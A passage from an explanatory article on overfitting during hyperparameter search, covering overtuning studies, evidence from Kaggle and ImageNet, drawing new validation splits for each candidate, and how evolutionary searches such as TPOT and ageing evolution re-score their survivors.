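| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated 5 times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
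| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |
| Area under the ROC curve as the metric | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss as the metric | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |

XGBoost and CatBoost combine many small decision trees and are much more flexible than Elastic Net. The factor of 15 for CatBoost may exaggerate the harm, since relative overtuning also rises when tuning can improve a model only slightly. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

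Two further models estimate the losses in percentage points. For CatBoost with 500 examples, holdout and accuracy, the fitted meta-overfitting is about 5.1 points and the test regret about 1.8, so roughly two thirds of the inflation does not lead to a worse choice of configuration. Repeated cross-validation lowers the two figures to about 2.3 and 1.0. These estimates are rough because the models assume that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others, and Schneider and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

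The odds of overtuning rise as a search goes on, but not indefinitely. In the fitted model they more than double in the first 250 candidates, peak at about 380 and are slightly lower at 500. (The fitted curve is a parabola, so the small decline at the end may not be real.)

One reason is that overtuning can change only when a new candidate takes the lead. If all candidates are equally good, the t-th has a 1/t chance of taking the lead. A random search therefore produces, on average, about 4.5 new leaders in its first 50 candidates and only 2.3 in the next 450. A new leader can also undo earlier damage, because overtuning drops to zero if that leader is truly the best so far. Overtuning may not level off so soon in an adaptive search, which looks for new leaders near the old ones.

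Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian methods over 250 candidates. Bayesian optimization raised the odds of overtuning by 9% with one method and 21% with the other, but the typical relative overtuning was about a quarter smaller. One of the methods, HEBO, also had a lower test regret than random search, by 0.2 points on average, while the other showed no clear difference. (Resplitting slightly raised the odds of overtuning overall, but lowered them for holdout with the area under the ROC curve.)

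### Evidence of little harm

People have reused some public benchmarks thousands of times, apparently with little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, the 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues, covered 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, which gives the scores teams see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. If teams overfit to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

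In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores stayed close. In the exception, the public and private test sets were not a proper random split. Among the top 10% of submissions, two more competitions had substantial gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. In the remaining competitions, the gap was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Many of the gaps were larger than chance would produce, particularly for the top submissions, so some overfitting may have occurred, but too little to matter. The more recent *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, although a few competitions have large differences.

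Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks by following the original creators' collection methods. They gathered 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then used them to test models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

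Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the models had overfit. Researchers had tuned the later models on a test set that others had already used for years, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further than those of the early models, but they fell less. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the order of the models barely changed. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest of their new ImageNet candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

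Fregonara and colleagues, the Delft researchers who let a search choose by test accuracy, offer a more direct measurement. The advantage of choosing by test accuracy is the test regret of an ordinary search, measured on a finite test set. These are the averages over eight architectures:

| Benchmark | Task | Labelled examples | Classes | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | does one sentence follow from another? | 2,767 | 2 | 1.8 points |
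| MNIST-1D | recognising digits turned into signals | 4,000 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| MRPC | do two sentences mean the same? | 4,076 | 2 | 1.3 points |
| CoLA | is a sentence grammatical? | 9,594 | 2 | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | recognising objects in photographs | 60,000 | 10 | 0.1 points |

The advantage was smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs in 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. The two ways of choosing tied in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, nearly always because they picked the same setting, but in only 13% of runs on MRPC.

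When Fregonara and colleagues rescored their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues, the settings picked by test accuracy were no longer detectably better. At least on CIFAR-10, then, the advantage was mostly luck, and the table probably overstates how much an ordinary search loses.

Access to the test set distorted comparisons when only one model had it. Of the 40 models, 18 moved ahead of another model when given sole access, compared with two when all the models had access.

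### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as damage. A search that improves accuracy by 0.5 points and then loses 0.6 has a relative overtuning of 1.2, which Schneider and colleagues count as severe. Roelofs and colleagues would call a 0.6-point loss in a Kaggle competition small. Both descriptions are reasonable. Whether the loss matters depends on how much compute the search used and what the model is for.

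Data size probably explains most of the rest. With 500 examples and an 80/20 holdout, the search scores candidates on only 100 examples. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points, which is larger than the effect of many hyperparameters. The four Kaggle accuracy competitions with the most submissions had public test sets of 3,171 to 530,455 examples. At the same accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the smallest of these sets and below 0.2 points for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

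Agbaria's bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (2026), shows the same effect in another setting. Agbaria ran 480 searches of 30 trials each to adapt four small language models to two tasks. With 8,980 validation examples, meta-overfitting averaged 0.2 points and overtuning averaged 0.04 points. With 1,257 examples, they averaged 0.9 and 0.28 points.

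The number of classes should matter in theory, and ImageNet has 1,000, but the evidence for this is weaker. Schneider and colleagues saw more overtuning on two-class tasks in both TabZilla and TabRepo. However, they scored two-class tasks by the area under the ROC curve and multi-class tasks by log loss, so the metric may explain some of the difference. In the Delft results, MNIST-1D with ten classes and MRPC with two have almost the same number of examples and similar advantages.

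A search is also less likely to pick a model that scored well by luck when the candidates are similar. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that many Kaggle entries are similar because teams use the same standard software. A search that mixes very different algorithms, or tunes very flexible ones, probably has less of this protection.

The strength of the search matters too, although it is hard to separate from the other factors. The Delft searches drew only 30 settings at random, and Kaggle teams had their own ideas to guide them. Cawley and Talbot's optimizer used only the validation score, and it did harm within 40 steps on samples of 64 points. In experiments by Schröder and colleagues, Bayesian search inflated scores more than random search did.

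Agbaria found that Bayesian search also overtuned more than random search in later trials, whereas Schneider and colleagues found that it overtuned slightly more often but by a smaller amount. Agbaria found small differences and ran no significance tests, so the conflict may be only noise. None of these studies followed an evolutionary search through thousands of candidates.

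## Does drawing a new random split for every candidate help?

The searches described so far scored all their candidates on the same split, so a candidate that happened to suit that split kept its advantage to the end. One possible remedy is resplitting (often called reshuffling), which means drawing a new random split into training and validation data for each candidate. Each candidate still trains as many times as before, but some now get easier validation examples than others.

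Most search software tests every candidate on the same data splits. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) reviews the code, examples and tutorials of 12 widely used search tools. Nine used fixed splits, and the other three were inconsistent or unclear. In one example for the library Optuna, the split changes with every candidate only because the code sets no random seed. The researchers suspect that the habit of fixing the split comes from paired statistical tests, which compare two methods on identical data to reduce noise. They found no published discussion of whether fixed splits suit hyperparameter search.

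### Split difficulty and luck

As before, a candidate's score on one split has three parts:

score = true quality + split difficulty + split-specific luck

Suppose the difficulty of a split, which affects all candidates scored on it equally, varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and each candidate's luck on a split varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The combined standard deviation is 1.44 points, which is about right for a classifier with 85% accuracy on 600 validation reviews.

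If candidates A and B share a split, subtracting one score from the other cancels the split's difficulty. Only the two luck terms remain, so the noise in the comparison is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13 points. If A and B each get their own random split, the difficulty does not cancel and the noise is √(2 × (1.2² + 0.8²)) = 2.04 points. When A is truly one point better than B, it gets the higher score 81% of the time on a shared split and 69% of the time on separate ones.

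Averaging over several splits reduces the noise. If each candidate's score is averaged over its own four random splits, the noise falls to 1.02 points, slightly less than with one shared split, but this takes four times as many evaluations. If both candidates use the same four splits, the noise falls to 0.57 points.

The argument for resplitting depends on what happens over a whole search, even though resplitting looks like a mistake in a single comparison. On a fixed split, scoring A again gives the same result, apart from any randomness in training, so repetition cannot reveal that A was lucky with that split. Candidates with settings close to A's probably share that luck.

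These figures assume that every split uses fresh data, but in practice all the splits divide the same finite pool. With 3,000 reviews and 600 in each validation set, about a fifth of the reviews in one validation set also appear in any other. Averaging over many splits therefore removes only the noise from how the pool was divided, as with repeated cross-validation.

### How much noise each method adds

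Nagler and colleagues worked out how the choice of split affects both the noise in each score and the correlation between scores. Let n be the number of examples available to the search, and α the fraction that each split uses for validation. For large n, the covariance between the errors in two candidates' scores is approximately

(1/n) · c · K

K is the covariance of the two candidates' losses on a single fresh example, and c depends only on how the search divides the data. For holdout, c is the probability that a given example is in both candidates' validation sets, divided by α².

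With a fixed split, the two validation sets are the same, so the probability is α and c = 1/α, which is 5 when α is 20%. With resplitting, the two validation sets are independent draws, so the probability is α² and c falls to 1. The variance of each candidate's own score depends on only one validation set, so its factor is still 5. Resplitting therefore leaves each score as noisy as before but multiplies the correlation between two candidates' errors by 0.2. In the example above, the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.14.

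In cross-validation, every candidate is scored on the whole pool, because each example is in a validation fold exactly once no matter how the search divides the data. Both factors therefore equal 1 with or without resplitting, which is why resplitting barely changes cross-validation. Averages over several random holdout splits fall between a single holdout split and cross-validation.

| Method, with 20% validation data | Training runs per candidate | Variance factor | Correlation factor, fixed | Correlation factor, resplit |
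|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Two random holdout splits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Five random holdout splits | 5 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can use these factors to correct the earlier figures for drawing all splits from one pool. The last column again shows how often a candidate that is truly one point better than another gets the higher score.

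| How A and B get their scores | Noise if every split had fresh data | Noise with one pool of 3,000 | Better candidate scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed split | 1.13 points | 1.13 points | 81% |
| A separate random split each | 2.04 | 1.89 | 70% |
| Average of four separate splits each | 1.02 | 1.04 | 83% |
| Average of four shared splits | 0.57 | 0.72 | 92% |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 98% |

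Four shared random splits do worse than the simple calculation suggested because their validation sets overlap. More random splits would bring the noise down towards 0.51 points but not below it, since that much comes from the 3,000 reviews themselves. Five-fold cross-validation reaches this limit with five training runs because its folds don't overlap. The approximation ignores differences between training sets, which matter more in small datasets, so cross-validation on a few hundred examples will be somewhat noisier than the approximation implies.

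### Why noisier comparisons can lead to a better choice

Suppose a search tries two groups of candidates. Every candidate in group A has a true accuracy of 86%, and every candidate in group B has 85%. The settings within each group are so similar that all its candidates make the same mistakes.

On a fixed split, all the members of A get one score and all the members of B get another, so the size of the groups makes no difference. A wins 81% of the time, as in the comparison of two candidates. With resplitting, each member gets its own split, and a group of 100 has in effect been tested on 100 different splits. These are the chances that the winner comes from A:

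| Candidates in group A | Candidates in group B | Fixed split | Resplitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 70% |
| 10 | 10 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 81% | 86% |
| 1 | 100 | 81% | 7% |

When there are many good candidates, resplitting makes it unlikely that all of them get hard splits. Nagler and colleagues call this hedging. But if there is only one good candidate and many worse ones, each worse one gets its own chance at an easy split, and one of them will almost certainly beat the good one.

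Their theorem puts this trade-off into a formula. Let R be the true error, λ̂ the candidate with the best validation score and λ* the truly best one. Then the expected loss from choosing λ̂ is at most

E[ R(λ̂) − R(λ*) ] ≤ σ√d · [ 8 + B − A ]

where

B = 48 · [ √(1 − τ²) · √(log J) + τ · √(1 + log 3κ) ]

A = √(1 − τ²) · (σ_min/σ) · √( log( σ / (2mη²) ) )

The logarithms containing κ and m count as zero if they are negative. The symbols are:

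- τ² is the correlation factor from the first table, which is 1 for a fixed split and 0.2 for resplit holdout.
- σ and σ_min are the largest and smallest standard deviations of the noise in a candidate's score.
- d is the number of hyperparameters, and J is the number of candidates.
- κ is large if the errors of two candidates become unrelated as soon as their settings differ a little, and small if all candidates have nearly the same error.
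- m is how steeply the true error rises as one moves away from the best settings.
- η is how widely the candidates are spaced.

B reflects the risk that a candidate far from the optimum wins by luck, and A reflects the chance that a candidate close to the optimum wins by luck. Resplitting increases both, so its overall effect depends on which one increases more.

A is large when m is small, meaning that the loss surface is flat near its minimum and many candidates are almost as good as the best. If the surface is steep, A is zero and resplitting can only add noise. In *The surprising effect of reshuffling the data during hyperparameter tuning*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Nagler combines the relevant quantities into a signal-to-noise ratio, mη²/σ. By the formula above, A is zero once this ratio reaches one half.

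The effect of resplitting on B depends on κ. If κ is small, the validation errors on a fixed split are close to the true errors plus a constant, so the ranking is almost perfect and resplitting would make it worse. If κ is large, the fixed split already gives each candidate a different error, so resplitting adds less risk. Resplitting is therefore most likely to help when the surface is flat and the noise is only weakly correlated.

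The formula is useful for identifying these conditions, but it doesn't show that resplitting helps. With 500 candidates and κ = 4, B rises from about 90 on a fixed split to about 147 with resplit holdout. No realistic value of A could make up the difference, so the bound would favour the fixed split if read literally. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that the constants come from a worst-case analysis and have little practical meaning. The theorem also covers only a fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't describe a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates.

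Real validation surfaces may well be flat enough for new splits to help. Schneider, who worked on the reshuffling study, reports in a thesis on hyperparameter optimization that these surfaces tend to have broad plateaus and few separate optima.

### A simulation

Nagler and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, without training any models. The true error was m(λ − 0.5)²/2 for a single hyperparameter λ, so the best setting was 0.5. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of m, κ and τ. In each simulation, they added random noise with the chosen correlation to the true errors, picked the setting with the lowest noisy error, and recorded its true error.

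Nagler's slides show results for m = 2, 10 and 20 and for four values of κ. On a fixed split, the noise at two settings 0.5 apart has a correlation of 0.995 with κ = 0.04, 0.88 with κ = 1, 0.61 with κ = 4, and practically zero with κ = 100.

On the flattest surface (m = 2), less correlation between candidates led to a better final choice whenever κ was at least 1. At κ = 0.04, resplitting made the choice worse, because the scores on the fixed split followed the shape of the true curve almost exactly. On steeper surfaces, resplitting made the choice worse even when the correlations were weaker.

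This agrees with the theory, but the simulation shares the theory's main assumption that the noise is normally distributed with this particular form of correlation. Experiments with real models are needed to tell whether real searches are more like m = 2 or m = 20.

### The benchmark

In those experiments, Nagler and colleagues used four algorithms on ten large two-class datasets, which have fewer than 100 features each and cover subjects such as flight delays and bank marketing. They drew samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from each dataset for the search, and another 5,000 examples as a test set. They did this ten times with new samples. Schneider and colleagues later analysed the resulting data for overtuning.

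In the random searches, a given algorithm had the same 500 candidates under every splitting method, so any difference in the results came from how the search scored them. Each splitting method, from 80/20 holdout to repeated 5-fold cross-validation, had a fixed and a resplit version. To measure how well a candidate generalized, the researchers retrained it on all the data available to the search and scored it on the test set. The random searches alone required 33.6 million model fits.

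The main results are for the area under the ROC curve. Resplitting improved holdout substantially. It had a smaller effect on the average of five random holdout splits, and a still smaller one on 5-fold cross-validation and its repeated version, as expected from the correlation factors. For each method, resplitting generally did as well as fixed splits or better.

Resplit holdout reached about the same test performance as ordinary 5-fold cross-validation with a fifth of the training. Repeated cross-validation still gave the best final results when there was enough compute to run it.

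The comparison gave every method the same number of candidates but not the same amount of computing. With the computing used for cross-validation on 500 candidates, a search with resplit holdout could have tried 2,500 candidates, or scored each of the 500 on five splits. In a further experiment, two random holdout splits with resplitting were often competitive with three, four or five fixed ones. This suggests that averaging over a few splits and resplitting for each candidate may work well for the amount of computing it needs.

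Nagler and colleagues mostly present their results as curves, but Schneider and colleagues use the same data to estimate how much resplitting helps. For holdout scored by the area under the ROC curve, resplitting reduced the final test regret by 0.57 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Switching from fixed holdout to fixed 5-fold cross-validation reduced it by 0.58 points, although that figure also includes searches scored by accuracy and log loss. These similar gains fit the finding that resplit holdout and cross-validation end up about equal. The papers use the same data and share three authors, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

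### Searches that learn from their scores

To see how resplitting affects a search that adapts to its earlier scores, Nagler and colleagues repeated the random-search experiment with two Bayesian methods, HEBO and SMAC3. Each search tried 250 candidates and scored them by area under the ROC curve.

Both methods did much better with resplit holdout than with fixed holdout. They also beat random search, but by a smaller margin when all three used resplitting. The researchers conclude that, for performance on new data, the choice of search method may matter less than whether to resplit.

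The lead is probably smaller partly because resplitting makes the scores harder to model. On a fixed split, neighbouring candidates get similar scores, so the surrogate can learn from a few of them how scores vary. But some of that variation comes from quirks of the split, so some of what the surrogate learns is useless on new data.

Lévesque's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization: Overfitting, Ensembles and Conditional Spaces*, had already tried resplitting on 118 datasets. It tuned support vector machines, which are classifiers that look for the widest possible gap between two classes, and scored them by classification error. The searches used Bayesian optimization or CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws each generation from a normal distribution and then shifts the distribution towards the best candidates. According to Nagler and colleagues, drawing a new split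 for every candidate gave slightly lower true error on average, with both holdout and cross-validation. Schneider and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest with holdout. (The thesis also tried a separate selection set, which made the results worse.)

The small gain with cross-validation is a little surprising, since the theory predicts almost none. But the theory applies to large datasets, and on a small one the choice of folds also changes which examples each model trains on.

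Lévesque also found that a Bayesian search could do even better by returning the candidate its surrogate predicted would be best, instead of the one with the best observed score. This should work well with resplitting. The surrogate's prediction for a candidate draws on the scores of neighbouring candidates. On a fixed split, those scores share much of the same error, so averaging them doesn't remove it. If each neighbour had a different split, some scores would be too high and others too low, and their average would be closer to the truth. The Bayesian searches in the 2024 benchmark didn't choose their winners this way, so its results may understate what a Bayesian search could gain from resplitting.

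### Where resplitting does harm

Resplitting rarely helped when the benchmark scored models by log loss, and with small samples it usually made the final choice worse. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the right answer. The loss on an example is 0.11 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, and 6.9 if it gave it 0.1%. In a validation set of 100 examples, one loss of 6.9 adds about 0.07 to the average.

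A few hard examples can therefore make a split much more difficult than others. On a fixed split, every candidate is scored on the same hard examples. With resplitting, a candidate whose validation set happens to leave them out has a large advantage. In terms of the simple model, split difficulty is large compared with luck, and resplitting turns all of that difficulty into noise.

Nagler and colleagues trace the problem to their theory's assumption that replacing one training example changes the losses only slightly. This assumption usually fails for very sensitive measures such as log loss. They leave open whether a less naive form of resplitting would avoid the problem. Averaging over more splits reduces the damage, which was worst for a single holdout split.

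The benchmark also leaves out many common kinds of search, because it covers only tabular datasets with two classes and between 500 and 5,000 examples. Nagler and colleagues expect less overfitting to the validation set when there are more classes, so resplitting may have less to correct.

### Better choices, worse estimates

Schneider and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether resplitting reduces overtuning, which happens when a search ends with a worse candidate than one that led earlier. Averaged over all metrics, algorithms and splitting methods in the random searches, resplitting multiplied the odds of overtuning by about 1.04. If half of the searches with fixed splits overtune, about 51% would do so with resplitting. When overtuning occurred, its typical size was about 5% larger with resplitting than with fixed splits.

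With holdout and the area under the ROC curve as the metric, the effect was reversed and much stronger. Resplitting multiplied the odds of overtuning by about 0.77, which would lower a 50% rate to about 43%, and it reduced the typical size of overtuning by almost a quarter. The overall average effect is probably close to zero because it combines cases where resplitting helps, cases such as log loss where it hurts, and cross-validation, where it changes little.

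In the same holdout searches, resplitting widened the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error (meta-overfitting) by 5.5 points. The winner was still better than without resplitting, even though its validation score was much more misleading.

Both can happen in the simple model. Suppose a search compares 100 equally good candidates, with the same noise as before and a pool of 3,000 reviews. On a fixed split, the winner leads only by luck, and its score is on average about 2.0 points too high. With resplitting, the winner probably also had an easy split, and its score is on average about 3.4 points too high. Because the candidates are equally good, the extra inflation matters only if someone reports the winner's score as an estimate of its performance on new data.

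*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (August 2026) found a similar effect in neural networks for medical images. It compared fixed and resplit holdout in 12 combinations of dataset, network and sample size, measuring how far the performance estimate made during development was from the true performance. The fixed split's estimates were closer on average in 11 of the 12, and the difference was statistically clear in six. For one network on the RSNA dataset, the fixed split's estimates were closer by 4.9 points of area under the ROC curve with 300 examples and by 3.5 points with 100, although the 3.5-point difference could be chance.

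On the other medical dataset, BHAM, the two methods were about equal with 100 examples, and the fixed split's estimate was closer by 2.3 points with 1,000 and by 1.2 with 3,000. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, the methods never differed by more than 0.2 points. These results concern the accuracy of the estimate, so they don't conflict with the finding that resplitting can lead to a better choice of candidate. They mean that a search with resplit holdout needs untouched test data even more than one with a fixed split.

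## How should an evolutionary search re-score its survivors?

The searches in the resplitting benchmark scored each candidate once, but an evolutionary search also has to decide whether to re-score the candidates it keeps. If it draws a new split for each generation but never re-scores its survivors, a candidate first scored on an easy split keeps its inflated score and goes on beating newcomers scored on harder splits. With the noise assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 1.2 points for split difficulty), the easiest of 100 splits is about 3 points easier than average, and candidates first scored on it would keep that advantage for the rest of the search.

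Suppose a tiny search keeps one survivor and tries one new candidate in each generation. The accuracies below are invented.

| Candidate | True accuracy | Generation 1 (split 3 points too easy) | Generation 2 (split 2 points too hard) | Generation 3 (average split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 88% | 81% | |
| B | 87% | | 85% | 88% |
| C | 86% | | | 87% |

Without re-scoring, A keeps its 88%, which beats B's 85% and C's 87%. The search returns A, the worst of the three.

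Suppose the search scores its survivor again in each generation and uses the average. A's second score brings its average down to 84.5%, so B replaces it. In generation 3, B's average rises to 86.5%, but C has 87% from its only score, so the search returns C. C is actually 3 points better than A but one point worse than B. B scored higher than C on the one split used for both, but B's average also includes its score on the hard split from generation 2, which was never used to score C.

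### Averaging over a candidate's lifetime

Evans and colleagues built this kind of re-scoring into TPOT, the tool that evolves whole pipelines. Their version works as follows:

1. In each generation, the search uses a new random seed to cut the training data into five new folds, with the same class proportions in each.
2. It scores each candidate by cross-validation on those folds. The score is a weighted F1, which combines how many of a model's predictions for a class are right with how many members of that class it finds.
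3. A candidate's fitness is the average of all its scores since it entered the population.
4. The search chooses survivors by fitness and by the number of components in the pipeline, since it prefers simple pipelines.
5. It clears its stored set of the best trade-offs between fitness and simplicity, and rebuilds the set from the current population. Otherwise a candidate could stay in the set because of one good score long ago.

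At the end, the search returns the candidate in the current set with the highest average score. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes the same problem in searches that collect many different good solutions. If such a search scores each solution only once, its archive fills up with solutions that scored well by chance.

The compute required depends on the number of folds k, the number of generations G, the number of new candidates per generation N, and the population size P, which equals N by default.

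| Method | Training runs | With k = 5, G = 100, N = P = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed folds, one scoring per candidate | k · G · N | 50,000 |
| New folds each generation, survivors re-scored | k · G · (N + P) | 100,000 |
| Cross-validation repeated r times for every candidate | r · k · G · N | 500,000 if r = 10 |

Re-scoring survivors therefore takes less compute than repeated cross-validation whenever r is more than 2. It saves compute by dropping weak candidates early.

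The formula for the amount of computation includes the survivors in every generation, but the published pseudo-code scores only the new candidates. If the program followed the pseudo-code exactly, each candidate would be scored only once, and candidate A would win again. The results suggest that the actual program did re-score survivors. It completed fewer generations than standard TPOT in the same time (p = 0.003), for example 62 against 189 on the car dataset. Its winners were also very young, whereas lucky candidates that kept their first scores would probably have stayed in the lead for many generations.

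### The comparison with standard TPOT

Evans and colleagues started with 42 benchmark datasets and dropped those on which the search could not finish two generations, which left 28. They ran both versions for one, three and six hours on identical hardware. They split each dataset in half five times, each time searching on one half and testing on the other, then swapping the halves.

| Search time | Datasets with results | Re-scoring better | Re-scoring worse | Tied | Corrected p-value |
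|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 3 hours | 24 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 6 hours | 28 | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0.011 |

These counts come from the paper's table of average scores; its text gives slightly more losses (6, 9 and 9). The p-values are corrected for running three tests. After six hours, the winner's internal score was also closer to its test score than with standard TPOT (p = 0.001), and the winning pipelines were no more complicated.

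The median gain after six hours was only about 0.1 points, but five datasets gained between 3 and 12 points. The largest gain was on connect-4, where re-scoring reached 84.1% and standard TPOT reached 71.8%, although both had completed only about three generations.

Overfitting to the folds is unlikely to explain a 12-point gain. Connect-4 has about 67,000 examples, and the search used half of them, so the standard error of a score is under 0.3 points. Yet standard TPOT's internal score differed from its test score by 4.9 points. The gap was 8.4 points on jungle, another large dataset.

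The order of the data may be responsible. TPOT builds on scikit-learn, whose standard folds follow the order of the rows unless the user asks for shuffling. If a file lists similar cases together, each fold contains cases unlike those in the other four, and the scores are misleading in every generation. New random folds would solve this, but so would shuffling the rows once at the start. The comparison did not include a version with fixed, shuffled folds, so it can't separate the effect of new folds from the effect of shuffling.

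Fold-specific luck is a more plausible explanation on the small datasets. Re-scoring reduced the gap between internal and test scores from 5.3 to 3.0 points on australian (690 examples) and from 6.6 to 3.4 points on credit-g (1,000 examples). The test score rose by 1.0 point on both.

### Why were the winners so young?

A candidate's age is the number of generations since it entered the population. On 25 of the 28 datasets, the winner's average age after six hours rounds to 0 or 1. By contrast, standard TPOT's winners on the australian dataset were 322 generations old on average.

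The exceptions were blood, credit-g and cnae-9, where the winners' average ages were 32, 25 and 3. On each of them the standard deviation was about three times the average, which is the largest ratio ten non-negative numbers can have and occurs when nine of them are zero. So on each dataset, one run probably produced a very old winner and the other nine produced young ones. In nearly every run, then, the search had scored its winner only once or twice.

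Evans and colleagues see this as healthy turnover. They argue that a late candidate needs less testing because it descends from candidates that did well on earlier folds. The argument has some merit, since settings that pass through many generations have to work on many folds. But winners would also tend to be young if they were winning by luck.

Suppose a population has stopped improving and all its candidates are equally good. With the earlier figure of 0.8 points for split-specific luck, these are the expected errors for the luckiest of 100 candidates:

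| Scorings per candidate | Luckiest average is too high by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points |

The highest average will therefore usually belong to a candidate that has been scored only once or twice, although a hard split in the last generation can put an older one ahead. Re-scoring still limits the inflation, because a lucky newcomer leads for only a generation or two. The winner's score is inflated by about 2.0 points, as for the best of 100 candidates, rather than by 3.1 points, as for the best of all 10,000 that the search has tried.

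One remedy is to return only candidates that have been scored a minimum number of times. With a minimum of five, the inflation in this example falls from 2.0 to 0.9 points. However, this rules out everything from the last four generations, including any real improvements, unless the search uses extra training runs to score them again.

To avoid that problem, the search could score each of the 20 best candidates on the same ten new sets of folds after the last generation. This takes 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 training runs, or 1% of the 100,000 already run. The search should choose the winner on the new scores alone, because it picked the 20 finalists for their high old scores. The new folds still come from the same examples, so re-scoring wouldn't catch a candidate that happens to suit the whole pool of data.

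### Removing the oldest candidate

A search can also remove lucky survivors by limiting how long any candidate stays in the population. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) does this in a search for neural network designs. The search keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 at random, picks the most accurate as the parent, changes the parent's design slightly, and trains the result from scratch. It then removes the oldest network in the population, however accurate it is. The usual method instead removes the worst network in the sample, so a high-scoring one can stay for the whole search.

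With this rule, called ageing evolution, every network lasts exactly 100 steps. A design can stay in the population longer only if descendants inherit it, and each descendant has to reach a high accuracy in its own training run. A network that reached a high accuracy through a lucky training run will probably have less accurate descendants, so its design should disappear.

Real and colleagues compared ageing evolution with ordinary evolution in small experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space. Ageing evolution was significantly better on four of them, and in the two larger search spaces every ageing run beat every ordinary run. The exception was a set of very short runs. In a simulation with no neural networks, where the only difficulty was noise in the scores, the two methods did equally well on easy problems and ageing did better on hard ones.

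Ageing protects against lucky training runs, but not against a lucky fit to the validation set. The search scored every network on the same 5,000 withheld images. If a design happens to suit those images, its descendants probably will too, and retraining won't reveal that the fit was lucky. Drawing new validation images during the search would test for both kinds of luck, but networks of different ages would then have scores from different splits.

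Ageing also doesn't stop the search from finally choosing a network that scored well by luck, because it chooses from every network it has trained, including those it has removed. Real and colleagues partly dealt with this by taking the best 20 designs from each search, retraining larger versions for much longer, and choosing among those.

### New examples in every generation

In genetic programming, which evolves programs or formulas, re-scoring often takes little compute because there is usually no separate training step. The search only has to run each program on some examples, so it can score the whole population, including the survivors, on a new random subset of the training data in each generation. Gonçalves and Silva developed this method to control overfitting. One of their versions alternates between a single example and the full training set.

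*Using Genetic Programming to Model Software* (2013) groups the training examples by the value to be predicted, draws equal numbers from each group, and normally uses different examples in the next generation. Its author originally drew subsets to save computing time and found that this also helped the programs generalize.

The evidence is mixed, though. *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2015) tested several methods of this kind and found that the results depended too heavily on the data to draw a general conclusion about their benefit. Among the subset methods, subsets of random size never did worse than the other two and sometimes did significantly better.

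Re-scoring a machine learning pipeline means training it again, so using new subsets takes more compute in this case. A search can reduce the number of training runs by drawing one new holdout split per generation instead of five new folds. In the earlier example, this would take 20,000 training runs instead of 100,000, but each score would be noisier.

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, searched over pipelines of small language models that write and repair code. Each generation had 20 candidates, and the best two passed unchanged into the next. The search scored every candidate in a generation on the same 25 programming problems and used new problems for the next generation, so it re-scored the two survivors alongside the new candidates.

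Scores from a single evaluation were still 5–7% too high, and McAndrews concluded that they favoured "lucky genomes over good ones". A language model's answer to the same problem can vary from run to run, so a candidate can score well by luck even when all candidates get the same test. With only 25 problems, one lucky answer adds 4 percentage points. McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs.

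### When re-scoring makes the search worse

Re-scoring can also make a good survivor look bad. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a simple search that keeps one parent and makes one changed copy of it at each step. Each candidate is a string of zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring.

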